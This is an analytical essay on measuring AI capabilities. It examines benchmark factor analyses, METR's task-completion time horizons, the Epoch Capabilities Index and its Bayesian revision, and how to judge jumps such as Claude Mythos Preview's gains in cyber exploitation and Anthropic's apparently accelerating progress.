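Some of the disagreement comes from the rules for counting factors. According to Zhu, *From Benchmarks to Skills* gets its eight factors from Kaiser's rule and a threshold for total variance. Parallel analysis usually keeps fewer factors. The number of benchmarks also matters, because a second factor can appear only if several benchmarks share something that the others lack, and this is less likely in a set of only five.

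The number of factors that seem useful can also depend on the rule for counting them. Zhu predicted each model's score on a benchmark from its scores on the other 11. On four tests of professional and agentic work, three factors explained 81% of the variance, compared with 77% for a single average. Three factors therefore carried useful information, even though parallel analysis had kept only one. But the advantage was small, and it disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

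The ADeLe Team, whose own method rates tasks on 18 predefined abilities, points out a more basic limit, which is that an ability that all or none of the models in a sample have produces no differences between them, so it cannot appear as a factor. In the invented score table, agents A, B and C all fail Maths 3, so no analysis of those three could find the ability that agent D has. Even if a single factor perfectly explained past models' scores, the next model could still make a category jump.

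### One deep ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers work to improve them all together because customers want models that can do many things.

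Benchmark scores look about the same in both cases. Epoch AI gives a historical example of each. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, whereas early large language models learned to predict general web text and then outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks.

If the deep explanation is right, a large gain on one benchmark is good evidence of gains on others, including benchmarks that nobody has run. If the contingent explanation is right, even a uniform jump is several category jumps that happen to arrive in the same release. A developer who stopped working on one ability would then see scores for that ability lag while the others kept rising.

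Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic focused on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without extra work. Heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests the contingent explanation, but it is compatible with either one, since developers might buy data for one field and still find that the training improves others.

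As one test, Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and checking whether its scores follow the general component. A high correlation would be evidence for a deep ability. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual for a model. Researchers also tend to notice benchmarks on which leading models do badly, which could make exceptions to the general pattern seem more common than they are.

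Training experiments would give more direct evidence than correlations. A developer could train some copies of a model on mathematics, some on programming and some on neither, using the same total compute for each, and then test them all on both subjects and on unrelated tasks. Similar gains on every test from each kind of training would suggest a shared ability, while the contingent explanation would fit better if the gains were mostly limited to the training subject and similar tasks.

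Benchmark scores probably reflect one general ability along with some specialised ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)*, the paper behind Epoch AI's index, assumes that a single number can describe each model's ability. It finds that this number predicts most benchmark scores well, though it also finds examples of specialisation.

### Do stronger models specialise?

Psychologists have debated a similar question about people for about a century. In the 1920s, Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor explains less of the variation in test scores among more able people, an idea known as the ability differentiation hypothesis. In support of this hypothesis, Detterman and Daniel reported in 1989 that correlations between mental tests were highest in groups with low IQ. Other studies have found weaker effects or none, and some of the evidence may come from limitations of the tests.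 For example, if a test is too easy for able people, their scores bunch near the top and its correlations with other tests fall.

The same problem affects comparisons of AI models. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a general ability and an unrelated part specific to that benchmark. If their variances are v and e, the correlation between two benchmarks is

r = v / (v + e)

Suppose that across all models the variance in general ability, v, is 3 and the variance specific to each test, e, is 1. The correlation between two tests is v/(v + e), or 0.75. General ability varies much less among the strongest models. If v is 0.5 for them and e is still 1, the correlation drops to 0.33, even though strong models are no more specialised than weak ones. A rise in e would be evidence of greater specialisation, provided the tests were neither too easy nor too hard for either group.

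An early study, *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (2024), found that larger models tended to show stronger correlations between basic abilities. This is weak evidence against differentiation because the comparison used only eight models, in groups of two or three.

Krakauer comes closest to a direct test, by comparing models from different periods on MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval (a programming test) and MATH.

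| Release period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Specialisation among stronger models would explain the decline after early 2024. Krakauer links the decline to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which spend more computation on a problem before answering. These models gained most on tests where a long search for a solution helps.

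But four models are far too few to establish this, as Krakauer acknowledges. Even if four models had random, unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would account for roughly 60% of the variance on average. The average correlation in the last period was still positive, at 0.43, but this estimate is very uncertain. Some of these tests had also become easy for leading models, which lowers correlations, as explained above.

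Krakauer also looks for specialisation in what remains after removing the first component. In the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, but this is mostly a result of the calculation. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score, which would produce an average correlation of about −0.25 even without specialisation. The two clear positive correlations, 0.59 between MATH and GPQA and 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval, are more informative because they suggest that difficult reasoning and more routine problem-solving vary somewhat separately.

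Comparisons of models released closer together also show differences, though these do not clearly increase with strength. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found a correlation of 0.72 between scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and scores on GPQA Diamond for 34 models released between June 2024 and March 2026. The five best coding models were within 1.3 points of one another in coding but 9.1 points apart on GPQA. This contrast is weaker evidence of specialisation than it seems, because Amin chose the five by their coding scores, and models that are close on the test used to select them will usually be further apart on another.

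The differences between developers are easier to interpret. For a given coding score, Google's models averaged 5.5 points above the overall trend on GPQA and Anthropic's averaged 6.9 points below it, which agrees with the component analyses. But a developer's profile can change quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13.1 points below the trend, while Claude Opus 4.6 was about 3.5 points above it. Giving GPT-5.4 more computation at test time moved it by 7.8 points relative to the trend. Differences this large can therefore come from a product decision or a setting.

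Finer categories reveal more variation. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on questions generated from textbooks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well on recommender systems but differed widely on online and sequential learning, another branch of machine learning. One of these two models wrote the questions and the other checked them, which might have affected their results. An open model, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B, did well in most areas but worst of the open models in online and sequential learning, so weaker models can have uneven profiles too.

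Another approach is to give each model several ability scores instead of one. A summer 2026 version of the Epoch index has four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It includes human test-takers as well as models. Most people find the puzzles easy and the science questions very hard, while many models show the reverse pattern, so no single scale can represent both. The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis, but part of that improvement may come from differences between people and models rather than among models.

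The data behind the four axes are sparse, with scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-takers and benchmarks. Without extra assumptions, repeated fits produced different axes. The final version assumes that more expert groups of people are at least as good as less expert ones on every axis, and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. When a model has few scores, the second assumption raises its estimated abilities together. This could hide specialisation in the new models for which the question of one ability or several matters most.

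## Human completion time as a ranking of difficulty

The studies discussed so far estimate a task's difficulty from AI models' results. METR instead ranks tasks by how long a skilled person takes to complete them. It reports each agent's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent completes in 50% of attempts. A time horizon of two hours is easier to interpret than an index score of 166, but it describes weak and strong agents equally well only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for both kinds of agent.

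### How METR computes a time horizon

METR times paid professionals on each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start with no more background on the task than the agent. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire could finish in two hours, and someone who knew the project would probably be faster. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of METR's 228 tasks had no valid human time, so METR used an expert's value for them.

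METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β(log h − log t)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right side is zero and P is 50%. Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, roughly the value that METR's figures imply for Claude Opus 4.6. It succeeds on 78% of 15-minute tasks and 22% of 16-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. This equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 12 minutes for this agent.

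Because one curve is fitted to both short and long tasks, results on short tasks affect the horizon. In a 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, which lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve can reach 50% at a longer task length.

If every agent has the same slope, the formula is a Rasch model in which the logarithm of human time sets each task's difficulty. METR fits a separate slope for each agent, but predicted success still falls with human time for all of them, so every agent gets the same predicted difficulty ranking. Barry found that a common slope predicted held-out results best. He did not test a separate slope for each task, which would have let the ranking differ between weak and strong agents.

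Individual tasks depart widely from this ranking, but the horizon can still be calculated as long as average success falls as human time rises. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs of a task would all end the same way only 3% of the time. Some of these tasks were therefore much harder for GPT-5 than others, and human time did not predict which ones.

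### What a tenfold gain means

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, whether from 2 to 4 minutes or from 8 to 16 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks. They gave each task its own difficulty and related difficulty to human time through a spline, a flexible curve that they constrained never to fall as human time increases. Their model also allows for similarities between related tasks and between repeated runs of the same task.

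Difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. To check whether the curve was overfitting, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. On average, its predictions beat a straight line's on all 12 measures, but for most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

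Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on METR's chart. For example, using invented figures, 3-minute tasks might have a Rasch difficulty of 0, 30-minute tasks 0.2 and 5-hour tasks 2.2.

| Gain in horizon | Success on tasks at the old horizon | Success on tasks at the new horizon |
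|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes to 30 minutes | 50% to 55% | 45% to 50% |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 50% to 88% | 12% to 50% |

A user would hardly notice the smaller improvement. It would still look like a jump on the chart, because a slight gain in ability moves the 50% point a long way where difficulty barely rises with human completion time.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, objects more broadly that benchmark results may show which of two models is better but not by how much. The objection also applies to human completion time. Hours are a real unit, but they measure how long the tasks take people, and the distance between two models depends on how much harder the longer tasks are.

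The flat stretch matters most for models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly match the straight-line ones. They also estimated each model's ability on the Rasch scale and rescaled these abilities to fit METR's chart. The rescaled abilities matched the chart with an R² of 0.996, more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore measure model ability better than it measures human working time. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that the curve could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than those METR had, and that a straight-line fit would not show this.

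Their analysis gives each task one difficulty for all 26 models, so it cannot show whether the difficulty ranking is the same for weak and strong models. Evidence on that has to come from cases where people and models, or weaker and stronger models, respond differently to the same feature of a task.

### Where human time ranks tasks wrongly

Messiness is one such feature, since models do worse on messy tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But Kwa and colleagues also found that success improved at a similar rate on both. If messiness adds about the same difficulty for every model, human time ranks messy tasks as too easy for weak and strong models alike, and a ranking that corrected for messiness could still hold for all of them.

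Scrambling file names increased people's completion time from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The rise may be luck, but o1 did not show the fall to about 24% that METR's formula would have predicted with a slope of 0.6. People probably use file names to find their way around a project, whereas a model can read many files in seconds.

A comparison of METR's tasks with SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects, raises more doubt about a shared ranking because the ratio between a model's horizons on the two sets changes with the model's strength. Kwa and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus's horizon was 7.8 times as long on METR's tasks as on SWE-bench Verified. For the stronger o1, the ratio was only 0.8. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon therefore grew by a factor almost ten times as large on SWE-bench Verified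 as on METR's tasks.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the human times are inaccurate. SWE-bench Verified uses engineers' estimates of how long a fix would take someone who already knows the code, and these estimates seem too low, especially for the easier problems. Weak models solve mostly easy problems, so this error shortens their horizons the most and exaggerates later progress. If so, weak and strong models may still agree on which problems are harder. But developers may also have trained newer models more heavily on this kind of problem, which would also make the horizon grow faster on this benchmark. The two ratios cannot distinguish between these explanations.

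Even measured human times are noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. If one person takes an hour on one task and another person takes two hours on a second task, there is about a 26% chance that the second task is really shorter. With four successful attempts at each task, the chance is about 10%. Some of the apparent difference between human and model difficulty rankings is therefore error in the human times.

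ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies every task's time by the same factor would not change the ranking or the trend. But if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the measured times would understate how much longer those tasks take, and the doubling time could change. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

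Human time predicts difficulty less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2025 study by Kwa and Cheng, which found a low correlation between human time and AI success on video understanding, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time predicted success poorly across a broad range of job tasks. Nguyen and Fithian use as their reference a line on which human time explains half the variance in difficulty, equivalent to a correlation of 0.71. They judge the relationship between human time and difficulty on METR's software tasks to be strong overall but weak for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

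The same videos could be hard for all models even if their difficulty is only weakly related to how long people take. The correlation of 0.38 that remained between METR's models after accounting for task length also suggests that models share difficulties that human time doesn't explain.

### New tasks, different horizons

If human time ranked and spaced tasks correctly for every model, replacing some tasks with others of the same length would change the horizons only by chance. METR made such a change in January 2026, when it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the set to 228 tasks. It also moved to different testing software, which had a relatively small effect. The table gives the horizons in minutes.

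| Model | Old task set | New task set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the later GPT-4 version on the old tasks and 59 times as long on the new ones. The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

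Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, so many of the individual changes could be due to chance. But METR points out that these intervals describe the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, while the two sets overlap substantially. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found probably also contributed to the changes. Both GPT-4 versions have horizons in or near it, where a small change in success rates can move the horizon a long way. The increase from 16-fold to 59-fold therefore exaggerates how much the measured difference in ability changed.

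Long tasks add further uncertainty. The revision increased the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. Barry found that capping all human times at eight hours reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%, so the longest horizons do not depend mainly on a few badly overestimated tasks.

A gain in one kind of work can also lengthen the horizon for all software tasks. When Barry left out the tasks that METR had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from RE-Bench, five machine-learning research tasks on optimising code or models. On four of them, the average success rate rose from 25% for Opus 4.5 to more than 95% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also did well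 on other optimisation tasks. This looks like a category jump, but a reader who saw only the horizon would have taken it for general progress on long software tasks.

### The November 2026 update

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold gain each year.

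Faisal adds that the human times in the new task set are mostly estimates. This makes it hard to know whether the next tenfold gain will require as much improvement as the last one. If experts overestimate how long the longest tasks take, or if difficulty levels off beyond a certain length, horizons could keep doubling while ability grows more slowly.

Models do less well on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and the staff who scored the designs considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Meeting that bar presumably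 did not require a design to be useful to METR's researchers.

These results are hard to fit into a ranking by human time. Scoring a philosophical argument presumably takes a person far less than a working week, yet models that can complete week-long tasks with checkable answers still score such arguments worse than people do. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, is easier to apply when a program can check the answer. It has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, so developers may have produced a category jump in checkable work, which is mostly what METR's original tasks measured.

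Everyday work shows a similar gap. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks. Faisal describes how the investor Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate 80% horizons for real work. His estimates were about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Measurement error may explain part of this gap. Barry found that errors in human times generally make 80% horizons too short, and the length of everyday work is probably harder to measure than the length of a set task.

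METR has too few judgement tasks to establish a trend, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on hard-to-check work to stay difficult to measure. Judgement may act like messiness and add about the same difficulty for every model. Alternatively, the gap between checkable work and judgement may be widening as models get stronger. Difficulty rankings would then be changing with model strength, and a longer horizon would be an increasingly poor guide to how well a model does other work.

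## Capability indices and the size of a jump

A time horizon requires human working times, which researchers have measured for only a few sets of tasks. A capability index such as Epoch AI's does not need them, because it estimates both the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks from the same benchmark scores. Such indices can compare models released years apart, and in 2026 several groups used them to argue that progress had jumped or sped up. The apparent size of a jump depends on which benchmarks the index includes and on the assumption that a benchmark is equally hard for all equally capable models.

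### Placing models and benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Its formula is

log(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope. This is the two-parameter model from psychology, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep if the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

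Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to place the benchmarks on a single scale. Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and every slope is 1. An old model scores 50% on it, so its capability is 0. A newer model scores 88%, so its capability is 2. The newer model also scores 27% on a hard benchmark. That score corresponds to log-odds of −1, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is 1 above the model's capability, or 3. A third model, tested only on the hard benchmark, scores 73%, so its capability is 4. The first and third models are therefore 4 units apart, although they have no benchmark in common.

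The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The researchers left out models with three or fewer scores. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones, with a small penalty against extreme values.

The scores alone do not determine the zero point or the size of a unit. The predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. The researchers set both the zero point and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the first GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

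Epoch AI scales its public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit of capability in the original fit equals about 24 index points. OpenAI's o3, with a capability of 2.51, therefore scores about 147, which matches its published index score. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A gain of 14 points would raise a model's score from 50% to about 64% on a benchmark with slope 1, but to 95% on one with slope 5, which is why steep benchmarks saturate so quickly.

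### The assumption of shared difficulty

The formula gives each benchmark one difficulty and one slope, which are the same for every model. A Claude model and a Gemini model with the same capability therefore get the same predicted score on a coding benchmark, even if one of them specialises in coding. Because slopes vary between benchmarks, the difficulty order of two benchmarks can still reverse between weak and strong models, as it did for the shallow and steep tasks in the earlier example.

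The fit also uses each benchmark's average score, so it does not capture changes in which of the benchmark's questions a model finds hard. What counts as one benchmark affects the index too. The researchers point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding information.

They adopted the single number for simplicity and then checked how well it predicted the scores. It explained an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. Among the largest errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the coding test, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. This pattern agrees with the second component that Epoch AI found in much the same data.

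New benchmarks cause a different problem. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, the scores give little information about its difficulty, and the researchers think their method overestimates it. The first model to do well on such a benchmark then appears to be a larger advance than it is, until other strong models take the test and the difficulty estimate stabilizes.

### Narrow and broad gains with the same index score

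An index can give the same score to a uniform jump and a category jump. Suppose an index averages ten equally weighted benchmarks, each converted to the index's units, and last year's model scored 0 on all of them. The index rises by 0.2 whether a new model gains 2 units on one benchmark and nothing on the rest, or 0.2 units on all ten.

Now suppose that five of the ten benchmarks measured the skill that the first model improved. The same model would gain 2 units on each of those five, and the index would rise by 1.0. Its jump would look five times as large because the index's designers chose different benchmarks.

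Residuals separate these cases. A residual is the difference between a model's actual result on a benchmark and the result its index score predicts.

| New model | Rise in the index | Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Gains 0.2 on all ten benchmarks | 0.2 | 0 on all ten |
| Gains 2 on the one benchmark of its skill | 0.2 | +1.8 on one, −0.2 on nine |
| Gains 2 on all five benchmarks of its skill | 1.0 | +1.0 on five, −1.0 on five |

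In the last row, the residuals alone cannot show whether the model improved at one skill or improved by 1.0 on every benchmark and then gained another 1.0 on half of them while losing 1.0 on the rest, since both would produce the same scores. Deciding between these descriptions requires the change on each benchmark since the previous model, which here is 2 on five benchmarks and 0 on the other five. A category jump is therefore easiest to recognise when researchers publish both the gains and the residuals, grouped by the kind of work each benchmark tests.

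The real index fits the scores themselves, which flatten out near 100%, so its results differ from a simple average. If last year's model scored 50% on all ten benchmarks and every slope is 1, a gain of 2 units raises a score to 88%. If the new model scores 88% on one benchmark and 50% on the other nine, fitting a single capability with the curves held fixed gives a rise of 0.15, compared with 0.2 for the simple average. If it scores 88% on five benchmarks, the rise is 0.80 instead of 1.0. The index discounts narrow gains a little, but the rise is still about five times as large when five benchmarks measure the skill as when only one does.

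Residuals from a nearly saturated benchmark are mostly noise. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simple model of the index and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A score of 50% on that tier implies an index score of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. A surplus of 3 points would therefore be notable at 50% but within the uncertainty at 95%.

Residuals can also shrink as more models are added to the fit. If one model gains a skill and every later model has it too, the fit can account for the change with steeper curves for the benchmarks that test the skill. The curves then predict low scores for old models and high scores for new ones, so the residuals are small even if the first model with the skill was a category jump. Computing a release's residuals from curves fitted only to earlier models avoids this problem.

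Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering partly do this. A mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 170. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics, 4 points above its general score of 166. The gap between mathematics and its other abilities is larger than 4 points, because the mathematics benchmarks also count towards the general score.

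### The Bayesian revision

Epoch AI switched the ECI to a Bayesian model in November 2026. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, write that the change gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. The original method looked for the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted the scores. The Bayesian model assigns a probability to every possible set, given the scores and some prior assumptions.

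This helps with comparisons because two models' scores often share a source of uncertainty. Suppose one model's plausible range is 160 to 168 and another's is 163 to 171. If all the uncertainty comes from the difficulty of a benchmark that both models took, the two scores move together, and the second model is 3 points ahead in every plausible fit even though the ranges overlap.

Within two weeks of the revision, Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the change had made the index sensitive to how perfect scores are handled. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so an analyst who works with log-odds has to replace it with a slightly lower score. Replacing it with 99% gives log-odds of 4.6, while 99.9% gives 6.9. On a benchmark with slope 1, that is a difference of 2.3 units, more than twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5,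 although results on other benchmarks would reduce the effect on the model's overall estimate. The choice matters most for the strongest models, which have the most perfect scores.

A week after the revision, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 had scored 166 in late October. Some of the 8-point difference could come from the change of method, so measuring the jump requires Fable 5.1's score under the new method. The revised index still gives each model a single general score and treats a benchmark's difficulty as the same for all models.

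### Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of breakpoint

The most discussed jump of 2026 came with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and gave only to selected partners. The model's *System Card* (2026) uses Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

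To test for a change of pace, Anthropic took only models that raised its own best score and fitted two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to their scores over time. It then divided the slope of the later line by that of the earlier one. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3.

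The larger ratio comes from two models released two months apart, and over so short a period a one-time gain looks like a large acceleration. Suppose a company's models normally gain 15 points a year, and one release adds an extra 6 points that later models keep, while the yearly pace stays the same. If that release comes two months after the previous model, the total gain is 8.5 points, or 51 a year, which is 3.4 times the normal pace. Over a full year, the total gain is 21 points, which is 1.4 times the normal pace.

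The next release did not settle whether Mythos Preview was a one-time jump or the start of faster progress. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days later, and its index score was back on the earlier trend. But Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so a fit that includes only record-setting models would leave it out. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses one dataset that includes only models that beat all earlier ones, and another that includes every main numbered release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A dataset of the second kind would include Opus 4.7, which would weaken the apparent acceleration.

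Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable set could emphasise or play down the model's strengths. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which widened the error bars on its score. Anthropic found that the ratio stayed relatively stable when it removed groups of benchmarks and models, but it also reports that the size of the upward bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method.

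It is hard to tell from the ratio whether the jump was uniform. Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 in software engineering, research tasks and cybersecurity, but by very different amounts. On CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known security flaws, the score rose from 67% to 83%. On a compiler-writing task, the pass rate on complex tests rose from 66% to 77%. On a task that involved speeding up low-level code, Mythos Preview's best result was 399-fold. Opus 4.6 had reached 190-fold with the standard software and 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, so on that task changing the software increased the speedup more than changing the model did.

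One of the card's experiments also found a reversal between weak and strong models. Anthropic gave models 50 groups of crashes in the Firefox browser and asked them to turn one into a working attack. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two bugs. Removing those bugs must have taken away Mythos Preview's easiest route, but the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better without them. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet recognised the two bugs as promising and concentrated on them, but could not exploit them. An attractive route can thus make a task easier for a strong model and harder for a weak one.

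### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Anthropic's strongest claim was about cybersecurity, and outside researchers could check it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) built a separate index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and compared Mythos Preview with the straight-line trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

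Many people had thought the two models were about equal because some early tests used a weaker preliminary version of Mythos Preview, and others used benchmarks, such as Cybench, that the final version had nearly saturated. A nearly saturated benchmark cannot show how far ahead a model is. The gap became visible only when harder benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared. The seven-month estimate therefore relies heavily on a few recent tests.

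Most of the benchmarks measure exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it looked at real discoveries. Across 21 organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and a weaker model with the same budget might have found many of these flaws.

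Other evidence points to a modest gain in finding flaws. The security company AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Its practical advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are dangerous. Both follow from its skill at exploitation, since a working attack proves that a flaw is real.

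This is a category jump, but it is narrower than the label "cybersecurity" suggests. An index with five benchmarks for finding flaws and five for exploiting them would have put Mythos Preview closer to the trend. But an attacker needs both skills, so if earlier models could already find flaws, a jump in exploitation alone could make whole attacks possible.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR made a broader claim about Anthropic's models as a group in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff spent eleven weeks with access to internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

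The public evidence centres on the AECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so the interval understates the uncertainty at the low end.

Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single step at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Later internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that account much less plausible. The April system card lacked this kind of evidence because it takes several later models to distinguish a step from a steeper slope.

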